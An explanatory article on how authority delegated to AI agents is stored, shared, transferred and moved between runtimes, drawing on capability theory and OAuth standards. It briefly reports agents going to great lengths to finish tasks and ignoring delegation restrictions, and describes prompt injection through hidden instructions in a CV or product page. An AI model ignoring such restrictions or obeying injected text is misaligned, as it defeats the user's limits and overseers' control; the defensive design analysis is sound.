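# Whether Delegated Authority Can Be Moved Between Runtimes, Inherited by Other Agents or Passed to Tools

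## Authority, capabilities and delegation to AI agents

In computing, delegated authority is power that a person or organisation gives a program to act on their behalf. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the steps toward a goal and carries them out by calling other software. People now give such agents the power to read their mail, spend their money and change their files. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied how a machine should keep track of such powers, and much of the vocabulary for agents comes from that work.

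### The parties to a laptop purchase

A user authorises an assistant to buy one laptop today for at most $1,500 and to send the receipt to the accounts department. The assistant is an agent, and it may start a sub-agent, another agent that handles part of the job, in this case comparing prices. Both run inside a runtime, the environment that executes an agent, holds its state and connects it to tools. A tool is something outside the model that the agent can call to read or change something. In this example, one tool searches shops, another pays and a third sends mail. A tool usually relies on a service, such as the card company's payment system, which carries out the request and often belongs to someone else.

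*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties into five layers: the human user, the operator that deploys the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tool endpoints where operations take effect. All five are principals, meaning parties whose authority someone can state, limit and record. The operator matters even in a small purchase, because a company may forbid a shop that its employee would use. The runtime is not one of the layers, although the review elsewhere lists it separately as the party that holds the credentials. The tool layer is growing quickly. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

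The user's instruction is the root grant, the first authorisation, from which every later one in the task derives. It has four limits:

- one item
- $1,500 at most
- one recipient for the receipt
- one day

A system has to store these limits in some form. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), a draft comparison of authorisation standards, found that rival formats for a delegated permission tend to have the same fields. For the laptop, those fields might read as follows.

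| Field | Permission to pay | Permission to send the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the assistant | the assistant |
| On behalf of | the user | the user |
| Resource | the company card | the accounts department's inbox |
| Action | charge | send |
| Conditions | one laptop, $1,500 at most, today | one receipt, today |
| Delegation chain | user to assistant | user to assistant |

Even this short translation leaves out whether the $1,500 includes delivery and tax. A human buyer would probably ask about the tax, but a program is more likely to act on the figure alone. Bucci and Lu point out in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* that a credential is a reduced version of an understanding between people, and that a system can stay within its recorded authorisation while departing from what the grantor meant.

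### Ability, permission and authority

The payment tool may well accept an order for $4,000, but the assistant's ability to place one comes from the software it can reach and does not show that the user allowed it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) likewise distinguish what an agent can invoke, which depends on the available tools, from what it is authorised to invoke. Bucci and Lu warn that this distinction disappears in a system without explicit checks, and the software then does whatever it is able to do.

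Permission is narrower than authority. A permission is a rule that allows one operation on one resource. Authority covers every effect a principal can rightfully cause, directly or through others. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of a password file that Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. The system's rules let Alice talk to Bob, and she is willing to send him copies of the text, so Bob has authority to read the file. His authority depends on Alice's behavior as well as on who has which permissions.

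The same can happen with the laptop purchase. The price-comparing sub-agent has no permission to use the card, but if the assistant buys whatever the sub-agent recommends, the sub-agent in effect decides how the company spends up to $1,500.

### The access matrix and its two readings

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) introduced the standard model of who may do what. The model is a table with a row for each subject (anything that can act) and a column for each object (anything that needs protection). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

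| | Shop catalogue | Company card | Accounts inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | read | charge | send |
| Assistant | read | charge once, $1,500 at most, today | send one receipt, today |
| Price-comparing sub-agent | read | | |

In Lampson's design, the table's cells hold short labels such as "read" and "write", and the program that manages an object decides what most of the labels mean. An entry like "charge once, $1,500 at most, today" would therefore work only if the card company's software could interpret it and deleted it after the first purchase. A subject can copy one of its own rights into another subject's row only if the right carries a mark called the copy flag. Without this restriction, an untested subordinate program could freely give away access.

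Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table would waste space. An access-control list instead stores each column with its object, so the card has a list of the subjects that may charge it. The alternative is to store each row with its subject, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. (The word does not refer here to what a model is able to do.) Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe it as a ticket that is sufficient proof that whoever presents it may use the object it names.

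With an access-control list, the user or an administrator adds the assistant and its limits to the card's list. To pay $1,420, the assistant sends the name of the card and proof of its own identity, and the card company looks up that identity on the list. With capabilities, the user gives the assistant a reference to a restricted version of the card, good for one charge of up to $1,500 today. Narrowing authority when passing it on is called attenuation. The assistant presents the reference with its order. The card company checks that the reference is genuine and that the charge is within the limits, and does not need to look up who is asking.

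Many computer scientists came to regard access control lists and capabilities as the same information stored differently. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, called this a myth. They argued that it survives because people remember the table of permissions but forget the rules for changing it, and that without those rules the table shows permissions at only one moment. They pointed to three differences between the two.

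Under an access-control list, a subject names a resource in one place and its right to that resource is stored in another, while a capability keeps the name and the right together. A list also has to name its subjects, so somebody must keep those names current as subjects come and go. List-based systems cope by naming user accounts, which change rarely, rather than individual running programs. Lastly, whoever may edit a list can generally edit all of it, whereas a subject with capabilities manages only its own. Miller and colleagues treat only the separation of name and right as inherent in lists, and attribute the other differences to how people have built them.

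An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation concludes that giving each one an account or an access-list entry does not scale. Capabilities suit short-lived agents better because an assistant could give its sub-agent a reference to a catalogue without involving an administrator. However, traditional capability systems do little to track identity, which is a problem when an agent buys the wrong thing and someone needs to know whose agent it was. In its draft, the Foundation therefore asks designers to choose identifiers that let an auditor trace an action to a responsible person.

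### Ambient authority and tokens

A program exercises ambient authority when it can do something just because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without selecting and presenting a specific right. Opening a file is the usual example. The program gives the operating system a name, such as "report.txt", and the system checks whether the user who started the program may read that file. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world with doors but no keys, in which a door opens by itself when the right person walks up.

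Two Unix commands show the difference between giving a program file names and giving it open files. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program, cp, two names. Because cp must open the files itself, and the user might name any file, it needs access to every file the user can access. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" also copies the file, but the command shell opens both files first and passes them to cat already open. Miller and Shapiro observe that cat needs nothing else to do the job, although Unix still runs it with the user's full authority. Saltzer and Schroeder had already stated the general rule, called least privilege, that a program should run with only the privileges its job requires.

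An assistant working in the user's own browser, logged in to a shop with a saved card, acts with the user's authority, as cp does. Its request doesn't mention the $1,500 limit, so an order for three laptops would also go through.

On the web, programs commonly present their rights as tokens, strings of data that a service accepts in place of the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for bearer tokens, defines them as tokens that work for whoever presents them, without proof of possession of a key. A key-bound token works only with proof that the presenter has a particular secret key. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues), the issuer ties the token to a public key, and the client signs a fresh proof for each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies the token cannot use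 it if the private key cannot be copied out of the client. An attacker who can run code inside the client can still make it sign, which the standard leaves out of scope. The Decentralized Identity Foundation considers bearer tokens dangerous for agents at any layer, because tokens tend to turn up in logs and in the text that a model is working on. It wants a more predictable component outside the agent to hold the keys.

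### Why agents differ from ordinary programs

Unlike a conventional program, whose steps programmers write in advance, an agent chooses its steps while running. Zhou and Zhang stress that two routes to the same goal can touch different resources, so permission for one need not cover the other. Suppose the usual shop is out of stock and the assistant finds the laptop for $1,400 on a marketplace that requires a new account, the company's address and a phone number. The price is within the grant, but the user never agreed to open an account there or share those details, and could hardly have decided on this beforehand. If the payment tool stops responding and the assistant tries again, the company may also end up with two laptops. The prospect of punishment does not restrain an agent as it might an employee with a company card.

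The other difference is that agents read instructions and data in the same channel. The user's request, a shop's product page and a supplier's email all reach the model as text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given them. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruitment system to approve the candidate. A laptop's product page might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the receipt to an outside address.

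Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be completely cured. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists several defences, including detecting attacks, training models to put instructions above data, and marking for the model which text is data. The NCSC objects that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that developers may never be able to stop these attacks fully, as they can with SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into ordinary input.

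Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. An agent needs permission to use a tool endpoint, but the endpoint also supplies unvetted text, so the agent can end up following a stranger's instructions with the user's authority. Zhou and Zhang's remedy is the principle that outside information may influence a decision without granting authority. The assistant can take the laptop's $1,420 price from the product page, but nothing on that page can authorise it to add a recipient for the receipt.

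A reference monitor, a trusted component that checks every protected action before it happens, can enforce that principle. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gives three requirements for a reference monitor. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson rejected the operating system GCOS III partly because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. A language model is a far worse candidate, because nobody can test one completely and an attacker can alter its behaviour just by giving it something to read. An agent's monitor therefore has to sit outside the model.

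Surapani and colleagues check authority at every tool call instead of relying on one broad credential from the start of the task. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every access to every object and avoids relying on the results of earlier checks, because the authority may have changed since. In the laptop example, the monitor would compare the price with the $1,500 limit, look for an earlier order, check the date and refuse any recipient except the accounts department. It would still allow an order for a bad laptop at $1,499 from a dishonest seller, because that order breaks none of the limits.

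So far the assistant has worked alone in one runtime. Its operator may move it to another runtime today. Does its right to charge the card move with it? The assistant may also start sub-agents. How much of its authority do they inherit? It will have to call a payment tool, and what power should that tool receive so that it can pay for one laptop and nothing else? After any of these handovers, the card company may receive a charge for $1,420 and need to know who now holds the right to make it.

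## Sharing authority, transferring it, and acting on another's request

Suppose the price-comparing sub-agent has found a suitable laptop for $1,420 and still has the shop's page open. It would be convenient for the sub-agent to place the order, but the assistant has the right to charge the company card and the sub-agent does not. The assistant could share its right, transfer it, place the order itself at the sub-agent's request, or let the sub-agent pose as the assistant. The company gets its laptop in all four cases, but they differ in which principals can charge the card afterwards and whose name appears in the card company's log.

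### The four operations

In the table, A is the principal that initially has the right (the assistant), and B is the principal that needs it used (the sub-agent). A holder is any principal that can currently exercise the right.

| Operation | Holders before | Holders after | Name in the log | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | A | A and B | A or B, whichever acted | B's right expires or A revokes it; A keeps its own |
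| Transfer | A | B | B | B's right expires, or A takes it back if the transfer was temporary |
| Acting on request | A | A | A | A completes the task or refuses it |
| Impersonation | A | A and B, though the record shows only A | A | The credential that B uses expires, or A has it changed |

Sharing can duplicate a right that the user meant to be used only once. If the assistant and the sub-agent each hold a right to make one charge of up to $1,500, they can buy two laptops between them. To prevent this, the card company has to count purchases against the user's root grant instead of against each holder. Transferring the right avoids the problem because only one of them can buy at any time. But if the sub-agent crashes after receiving the right, nobody can buy the laptop until someone restores it.

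When A acts on request, no right is transferred. Lampson described an idealised "message system" that works entirely this way. Each process (a running program) has exclusive use of its own files and memory, and can reach anything else only by sending a message to the process that owns it. The system puts the sender's number at the front of every message, and the sender cannot alter it. If process 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The recipient can therefore check who is asking and refuse.

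B may still get much of the benefit of the right, as Bob could get the contents of the password file through Alice. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, call this de facto transfer, as opposed to de jure transfer, in which a user acquires direct authority to read something. (They use "transfer" more broadly than the table does, since the giver need not lose anything.) A copy is less useful than the right to read the original, because it goes out of date and depends on the honesty of whoever made it. A purchase has neither drawback, since the sub-agent gets the actual laptop it asked for.

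People who lend someone a password let that person impersonate them. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describe a night club that admits anyone who knows a personal secret code. A member who tells a friend the code can't later shut the friend out without changing it, and the club can't tell which of them came. The draft therefore counts an arrangement between A and B as delegation only if A can revoke B's permission separately and the log attributes B's actions to B.

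### Copy flags and transfer-only rights

Lampson's copy flag marks a right that its holder may share. The giver keeps its own entry and decides whether the recipient's entry also has the flag. An assistant that had "charge" with a copy flag could therefore give the sub-agent "charge" without the flag, and the sub-agent could use the right but not pass it on.

The flag restricts what a subject gives away but not what it receives. Lampson noticed that nobody could stop a subordinate program from cooperating with an independent third party, "for example, from cheating on a test", because the third party can add the subordinate to the list of those who may read the answers. Lampson suggested requiring the giver to also hold a special right, "augment", over the recipient. Without a rule like this, a marketplace could give the sub-agent its own account and the assistant could not prevent it.

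Some rights should have only one holder at a time. Sandhu and Suri (1992), in *Non-Monotonic Transformation of Access Rights*, call these transfer-only privileges and write the rule for them as a command. When subject S1 passes on a right over an object to subject S2, the system does the following:

1. It checks that S1 has the set of rights X over the object.
2. It enters the set of rights Y in S2's row.
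3. It deletes the set Z, which must be part of X, from S1's row.

If Z is empty, S1 keeps all its rights and the command shares authority. If X, Y and Z all consist of the single right "charge", the command transfers that right, and the assistant can no longer pay once the sub-agent can. Sandhu and Suri's examples of transfer include the Unix command "chown", which takes ownership of a file from one user and gives it to another, and a student who loses the right to edit an assignment on submitting it. They also define a copy flag that counts down. A subject that starts with a count of n can grant a right to others up to n times, so an assistant with a count of two could bring in two sub-agents but not a third.

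A transfer can be permanent or temporary. Barka and Sandhu's *Framework for Role-Based Delegation Models* defines a permanent transfer as one in which the giver cannot take the right back without going through the security office and has no further responsibility for what the recipient does. A professor who leaves a committee and gives the seat to a colleague makes a permanent transfer. In a temporary transfer, the giver cannot use the right for the time being but can revoke it, and remains responsible for the recipient's behaviour. In the laptop example, the transfer should be temporary because the assistant will need the right back if the sub-agent's order fails.

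Barka and Sandhu also ask whether the recipient has to agree. On a system that limits each user's storage, someone could create many files and assign them to a colleague, who would then be over the limit and unable to work. Similarly, a transfer could make a sub-agent answerable for a payment it never offered to make.

### Why transfer is harder to enforce than sharing

A system shares a right by adding an entry to its records. To transfer one, it must also remove an entry, and both changes must take effect together. If only the addition succeeds, the right has two holders, and if only the removal succeeds, it has none. This is easy for a single program that manages a single table, but harder when the runtime and the card company keep separate records.

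The giver may also have the same right by another route. Wang, Li and Chen, in *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems*, study systems that attach permissions to roles, such as Treasurer, and let users delegate their roles to each other. In their model, a user may act in a role either as a member of it or because another user has delegated it, and a transfer removes only the giver's membership. Suppose Alice is a member of the Treasurer role and Carol has also delegated that role to her. Alice can transfer her membership to Bob and still act as Treasurer through Carol's delegation. To make the transfer effective, the system would have to find and suspend every route by which Alice has the role.

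Revoking a transfer also takes more work than revoking a grant, because the system must restore the giver's membership in the role as well as remove the recipient's. Wang and colleagues therefore mark each delegation as a grant or a transfer. If a system lost that mark, it could remove the role from the recipient without returning it to Alice.

Even a transfer that works perfectly can defeat other rules. Wang and colleagues describe a company in which one Treasurer must prepare each cheque and a different Treasurer must approve it. The company lets Treasurers transfer their role to a clerk so that work can continue when a Treasurer is ill. Alice, a Treasurer, and Bob, a clerk, want to write themselves a cheque.

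1. Alice transfers her role to Bob.
2. Bob, now a Treasurer, prepares the cheque.
3. Alice revokes the transfer and gets her role back.
4. Alice approves the cheque.

The system accepts the cheque because two different people have acted, each was a Treasurer at the time, and Alice's role never had more than one holder. But the same membership has counted twice. Wang and colleagues therefore call a system secure only if delegation among a group of users never lets them complete a task they could not otherwise complete. This system fails the test, since without delegation Alice could not have done both steps and Bob could have done neither. An assistant that needs a second agent's approval could get around the rule even more easily, because it can start the second agent itself. A log that recorded whose right each step relied on would reveal that the same right had been used twice.

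### Why a token can be copied but not moved

A bearer token is a string of bits, so an assistant that sends one to the sub-agent sends a copy, and the original still works. The assistant may delete the original, but the card company cannot confirm this, so sending the token is never a transfer. By the definitions above, it is impersonation rather than proper sharing, because the copies are identical and the card company cannot tell which agent used one.

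A key-bound token has the same limitation. The assistant would have to send the private key with the token, and it could keep a copy of both. If the key is in hardware that never releases it, the assistant cannot pass the key on.

A right moves from A to B only if some party that A cannot overrule cancels A's copy. The issuer of the token can cancel the old token and give B a new one, so long as the card company then refuses the old one. A kernel, the trusted core of an operating system, can move rights between programs on its own machine. Lampson suggested keeping each capability in memory that programs can read but only the supervisor, his word for the kernel, can create. The supervisor can then delete an entry from one program's list and write it into another's. It controls only its own machine, so it cannot move a right this way when an agent moves to a runtime on another machine.

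*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes a related difficulty with SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), a design for certificates that grant permissions directly to cryptographic keys. Its designers considered separating the power to pass on a permission from the power to use it, so that a manager could authorise staff without having access personally. They gave up the idea because the manager could generate a new key pair and delegate the permission to it. A transfer rule that identifies principals only by their keys has the same weakness, because the assistant could "transfer" the card to another of its own keys.

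### Subject and actor in OAuth token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines token exchange, the usual way to get a new token for another party on the web. A program sends an existing token to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for one that suits a particular service. In one of the standard's examples, a website that receives a user's token exchanges it for one that works only at a backend service and expires after a minute.

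The original token stays valid after the exchange unless it is a single-use type, so the exchange is a form of sharing. An assistant that exchanges its payment token for one that the sub-agent can use still has the original.

The request for a new token must include a subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf someone will act. It may also include an actor token, which represents the party that will act. The standard uses these two tokens to separate delegation from impersonation. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the subject, so the service that receives it cannot tell that another party is acting. A delegation token identifies both parties, so the service can tell that the assistant is acting for the user. According to the standard, a request with only a subject token cannot produce delegation.

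For the laptop, the identity fields would look like this.

| Field | User impersonated by the assistant | User delegates to the assistant | Assistant delegates to the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | user | user | user |
| Current actor | none | assistant | sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | none | none | assistant |

Each new actor's entry contains the previous actor's entry, so a token can carry a whole delegation chain. However, the standard requires a service to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". The card company could refuse an order because the sub-agent is placing it, but not because an untrusted agent appears earlier in the chain. The actor entries only identify parties and have no expiry dates of their own, so they don't show whether the assistant received its authority for a day or for an hour.

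Another field, "may_act", identifies a party eligible to act for the subject. If the user's token lists only the assistant there, the authorisation server can refuse a request to make the sub-agent the actor. An operator can use this to forbid the assistant from delegating further.

This standard allows impersonation, and the server can limit it to certain rights, a short period or a single use. These limits make it safer than lending a password, but the service's log still shows the wrong party. The server's operator decides whether to issue tokens that name an actor. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's proposal for a further standard, points out that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across the main types of token, or to mark whether an actor is a person, an ordinary program or an agent.

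### Can a grantor forbid onward delegation?

In the 1990s, the SPKI designers disagreed about whether and how to control onward delegation. Ellison records that some wanted no control, some wanted a yes-or-no permission to delegate, and others wanted to limit the number of steps. The group chose the yes-or-no permission, partly because nobody could predict how many steps a task would need. Karp (2026) cites this permission in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* as an example of what not to do. Karp, who has promoted capability systems for decades, argues that bans and limits on delegation often make a system less secure and harder to use.

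He starts from the fact that a ban does not stop other people from using the right. Where people can't share a credential, Karp writes, "you can always proxy requests", meaning that the holder submits them on someone else's behalf. If the card company refuses the sub-agent, the sub-agent can send its order to the assistant, which can place it. Ellison attributes the same argument to the camp that wanted no control, which noted that a holder could lend out its private key or run a service that signs whatever the intended delegate sends.

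The argument assumes that the holder can communicate. Ellison replies that the lack of a network connection might prevent the holder from running a signing service, and that hardware can keep a key from being copied. The general technique for preventing communication is confinement, which means running a program so that it cannot pass information or access to outsiders. Miller and Shapiro note that earlier researchers had "proven" that capability systems cannot confine programs, but answer that the proofs covered only the arrangement of access rights and left out the programs that people write to control access. Bucci and colleagues, whose draft Karp edited, accept that a system can prevent both proxying and credential sharing, though "in only the most restrictive environments".

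A shopping assistant is hard to confine because it has to send mail and read shop pages, which can contain requests from somebody else. A small payment component that exchanges messages only with the reference monitor and the card company is much easier to confine.

A proxy also differs from a second holder. The assistant sees each order before placing it, can refuse it, and is named on the charge. Bucci and colleagues object that proxying keeps the audit trail from showing who was responsible. That is true of the card company's log, but the runtime could record the sub-agent's request next to the assistant's order. The power to refuse is a weaker safeguard when a language model exercises it. If the assistant forwards every order it receives, or obeys an instruction hidden in the sub-agent's message, the sub-agent can in effect use the card.

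Karp also argues that a ban on sharing prevents people from narrowing a right. He imagines someone who may query and update a database but may not delegate any further, and who wants to run a query with a program they only half trust. It would be safest to give the program only the right to query, but the ban forbids this, so the person is tempted to hand over their own credential, which is impersonation in the terms used above. The program can then update the database as well, and nobody can tell from the log whether the program or its user acted.

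SPKI's designers assumed that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would stop them from doing so. The first assumption is doubtful for agents. Bucci and colleagues expect agents to share credentials more readily than people do, and question whether an agent can keep a secret from someone who asks for it cleverly enough.

The same draft contains a proposal by Karp that could answer this. An Agent Policy Enforcer, which is not itself an AI, would keep the secrets and use them when the agent asks, so the agent would have no credentials to lend. In the extreme version, the agent could reach other agents and services only through the enforcer, so it could not secretly act as a proxy. Karp's enforcer would create the kind of restrictive environment in which a ban can work. It would also remove much of the harm he attributes to bans, because it could carry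 out the half-trusted program's queries and refuse its updates.

Karp also argues that grantors seldom know enough to set a sensible limit. A maximum of three steps may suit a supplier at first but break its service when the supplier adds a security check that needs its own step. A list of permitted recipients fails when the supplier reorganises. He thinks outsiders should not have to know how another company arranges its work.

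But some grantors have good reason to care. Ellison's example is the US Commerce Department, which might authorise manufacturers to declare their cryptographic software fit for export. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, and a manufacturer that passed the right to another firm would defeat that purpose. The cheque that needs two Treasurers is a similar case. Both rules are about who makes a decision, while Karp's examples are mostly about which program or department carries it out. A yes-or-no flag cannot distinguish the two, so it blocks a harmless helper program along with an unapproved decision-maker.

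The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, does separate them. In common-law countries, its default rule is that a delegate may not delegate, because whoever appointed the agent relied on that agent's judgement or honesty. But that person can consent to a sub-agent, and courts may infer consent from trade custom or the nature of the work. An agent can usually also leave routine tasks that need no discretion to someone else. By analogy, the assistant could let a sub-agent fill in the shop's order form but would need the user's consent before letting it choose the laptop.

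An agent can still hand the work to a stranger despite this rule, but the stranger's acts will generally not bind the person who appointed the agent, and the agent may be liable for the result. The law here resembles the alternative Karp prefers, which is to attach a request such as "Please do not delegate" and ask anyone who delegates anyway to give a reason. The reasons go into the log, where the grantor can see which rules need changing. Bucci and colleagues mention an experimental system of this kind, Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, which warned users when a delegation would break company policy and let them go ahead if they justified it.

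Karp argues for requests because most people want to obey a policy unless it keeps them from doing their job. That argument is much weaker for agents. Bucci and colleagues themselves say that agents have gone to great lengths to finish their tasks and are likely to ignore restrictions on what they delegate. Requests also can't be enforced, while Bucci and Lu, in the companion draft from the same foundation, ask for limits that remain enforceable as authority moves between organisations.

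Karp can reply that delegators can rely on responsibility instead. In an April 2026 mailing-list exchange that Hardman (2026) quotes, he says that each delegator can hold its own delegate responsible. Suppose Alice passes a right to Bob, Bob passes it to Carol, and Carol passes it to Dave, who misuses it. Alice then holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. This should work among companies that have contracts with each other. But if Dave is an agent that existed for three seconds, Carol has nobody to punish, and Bucci and colleagues concede that this removes almost all the benefit of tracking responsibility. The chain is then useful only up to the last person or company in it.

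Karp is right that a ban on delegation alone does not stop a holder from using a right on someone else's behalf. It can still keep B from becoming a holder, provided that the issuer or the card company enforces it and A has no credential to lend. For the laptop purchase, the user's token could list the assistant as the only permitted actor for payments, and the key could be kept in a component outside the model. The ban should cover only the card, so that the assistant can still give its sub-agent a narrow right to read the shop's catalogue. The sub-agent could still persuade the assistant to buy a particular laptop. The limit of one laptop and $1,500 protects the company in that case, since it applies no matter who asked for the purchase.

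## Moving authority between runtimes

The assistant has chosen a $1,420 laptop but not yet ordered it when the operator moves the assistant from an office computer to a cloud server. The operator might do this because the office computer shuts down at night or has crashed, or because another supplier's model is cheaper. The move only requires copying files and starting a program. Whether the cloud server can then charge the company card depends on what the files contain and what the card company accepts, but whether it is allowed to depends on what the user and the company agreed to.

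### Program, saved state, credentials and authority

An operator can move four things, and moving one of them does not necessarily move the rest.

| What moves | In the laptop purchase | What a copy can do at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Instructions and code for comparing prices and ordering | Nothing until a runtime supplies a model and tools |
| Saved state | Notes on the chosen laptop and on what the assistant has done so far | Continue the task, if the notes are still true |
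| Credentials | The payment token, a private key, the mail login | Whatever the services accept from it |
| Authority | The user's agreement to one laptop, $1,500 at most, today | Nothing new, since copying files does not change what the user agreed to |

A runtime can have credentials without authority, for instance after someone restores a backup that contains an old payment token. It can also have authority without credentials, if the user has approved the move but the new token has not arrived. Credentials are often mixed with an agent's other data on disk. An agent's saved conversation may include an approval code, so an operator who copies the agent's memory can copy a credential by accident.

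### A program that arrives without permissions

Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, move the program alone. A publisher puts the agent's workflow, written instructions, data formats and requirements into a signed package. Anyone can inspect the package, so it should contain no secrets. It may state that the program needs a way to pay, but it cannot supply one. The runtime that receives it grants authority afresh:

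1. The runtime checks the package's contents and signature without running anything.
2. It checks whether the user trusts the signing key, because a valid signature does not show that a program is safe.
3. The user grants or refuses each permission and chooses the model, the tools and any personal data the program may use.
4. The runtime records these choices in a Run Plan, which identifies the exact package by its hash, a short fingerprint of its contents.
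5. Immediately before the program starts, the runtime checks again and refuses to run if the package, the trust decision or a permission no longer matches the plan.

The user would therefore have to approve the use of the card again on the cloud server. This keeps the office computer's permissions out of the new runtime but does not remove them from the old one. If the office computer's payment token still works after the user approves the card again, each runtime can buy a laptop.

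Fenoglio and colleagues ran three packages unchanged, each with a local model and with a commercial one. In separate timing tests of one of these packages, from a fictional airline, they approved all seven tools but refused permission to pay or buy, and checked that the refusals reached the component that runs the program. They also injected 716 violations, such as altered packages and expired consent. The runtime blocked all of them and accepted all 295 legitimate runs used for comparison. One group of 55 violations involved changes made after the runtime had prepared its plan. Without the final recheck, the runtime blocked only 31% of that group.

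These results are better evidence about changing models than about changing runtimes, because every run used the same runtime software. The violation tests also used simulated models and services. The design suits a program that starts a new job in each place. Fenoglio and colleagues leave persistent memory to future work, so an assistant moved halfway through a purchase would have to begin its search again.

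### One agent that continues elsewhere

In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) want the same agent to continue after a move, with its memory and unfinished work. They define the persistent agent as its identity, its memory (including pending tasks) and its "body", meaning a particular version of its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the host computer, the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent are all replaceable.

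In a simple move, the identity and the body stay the same, while the memory may grow but must have a traceable connection to what came before. However, two copies of the same files would both pass this test. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a unique authority to continue, which at most one cooperating copy may have. A move has six phases:

1. The source stops accepting work and raises a generation number. Cooperating software then rejects anything sent under the old number.
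2. The source saves a checkpoint, a record of its identity, memory, pending tasks and software version.
3. The destination checks that the record is intact and that it can meet the agent's requirements.
4. The destination connects its own model, accounts and credentials. The checkpoint may refer to secrets without containing them.
5. The destination loads the saved state but does not yet accept work.
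6. After further checks, the destination takes a new generation number, finds out what happened to any uncertain actions and resumes the tasks.

The authority to continue as the assistant is separate from the right to charge the card. Zhao and Zhao hold that an agent should not gain powers merely because its new server has them, and that any loss of powers should be visible. They also require that the name of a new machine or model must not replace the agent's own identity.

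They tested the design with their own software, Enoch. They moved an agent already in use from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from the coding tool Codex to Claude Code, and then from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, memory and 22 old task records. In a separate trial, one computer tidied four records and another calculated the totals from the result.

In a supervised series, the researchers then moved fresh agents from Codex to a system called Muse and back. A qualification run and five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In another round trip, the researchers killed a worker before it replied. The agent recovered and completed its task only once, and the system rejected a late reply addressed to the earlier attempt. None of the 14 copies exported during the seven round trips would run afterwards.

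The tasks in this series were small sums, and a human operator passed messages to and from Muse. No trial interrupted an agent during a payment or other outside action. Uniqueness also depends on the old copy's own software, which checks the generation number and keeps the old copy from running. Slack does not check that number, and neither would the card company. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover a detached copy with working credentials. Stopping such a copy would require the service to check the generation number, the issuer to revoke the credentials, or an external authority to decide which copy is current.

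### Why some capabilities cannot travel and tokens travel too easily

The kernel keeps capabilities in its protected memory, and a program refers to each one by a number. The Unix command cat, for example, receives its open file as a small number, such as 0. The kernel looks up that number in cat's own table, so cat cannot reach another file by inventing a number.

The number means nothing on another machine, where entry 0 may be a different file or may not exist. Sending the whole table would not help, because its entries refer to objects in the first kernel's memory and the second kernel has no reason to trust a table that arrives over the network.

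The source machine could remain the holder of the capability and forward requests from the destination, but it would then have to stay switched on. Alternatively, it could turn the capability into a message that other machines can check, such as a signed statement or a number too long to guess. A kernel would no longer protect it, and anyone who obtained the message could copy it.

A bearer token is a message of this kind, so once the operator has copied the assistant's files to the cloud server, both machines can use the payment token, as can anyone who finds it in last night's backup.

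### Tying a token to a key

Key-bound tokens prevent this kind of accidental move. Under the standard by Fett and colleagues, known as DPoP, the process is as follows:

1. The client generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It asks the issuer for a token and signs the request with the private key.
3. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
4. For every later request, the client signs a short statement that includes the address it is contacting, the type of request and the time.
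5. The service checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the statement matches the request.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, binds an access token to the client's certificate. The client proves that it has the certificate's private key when it opens an encrypted connection, and the service compares the certificate with the fingerprint in the token. If a company installs the same certificate and private key on several servers, all of them can use the same token.

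A copied token does not work on the cloud server unless the operator also copies the private key, and then both machines can use the token. The office computer could sign requests for the cloud server, but it would have to stay on. It is cleaner for the cloud server to generate its own key and obtain its own token, which the issuer can cancel separately from the old one.

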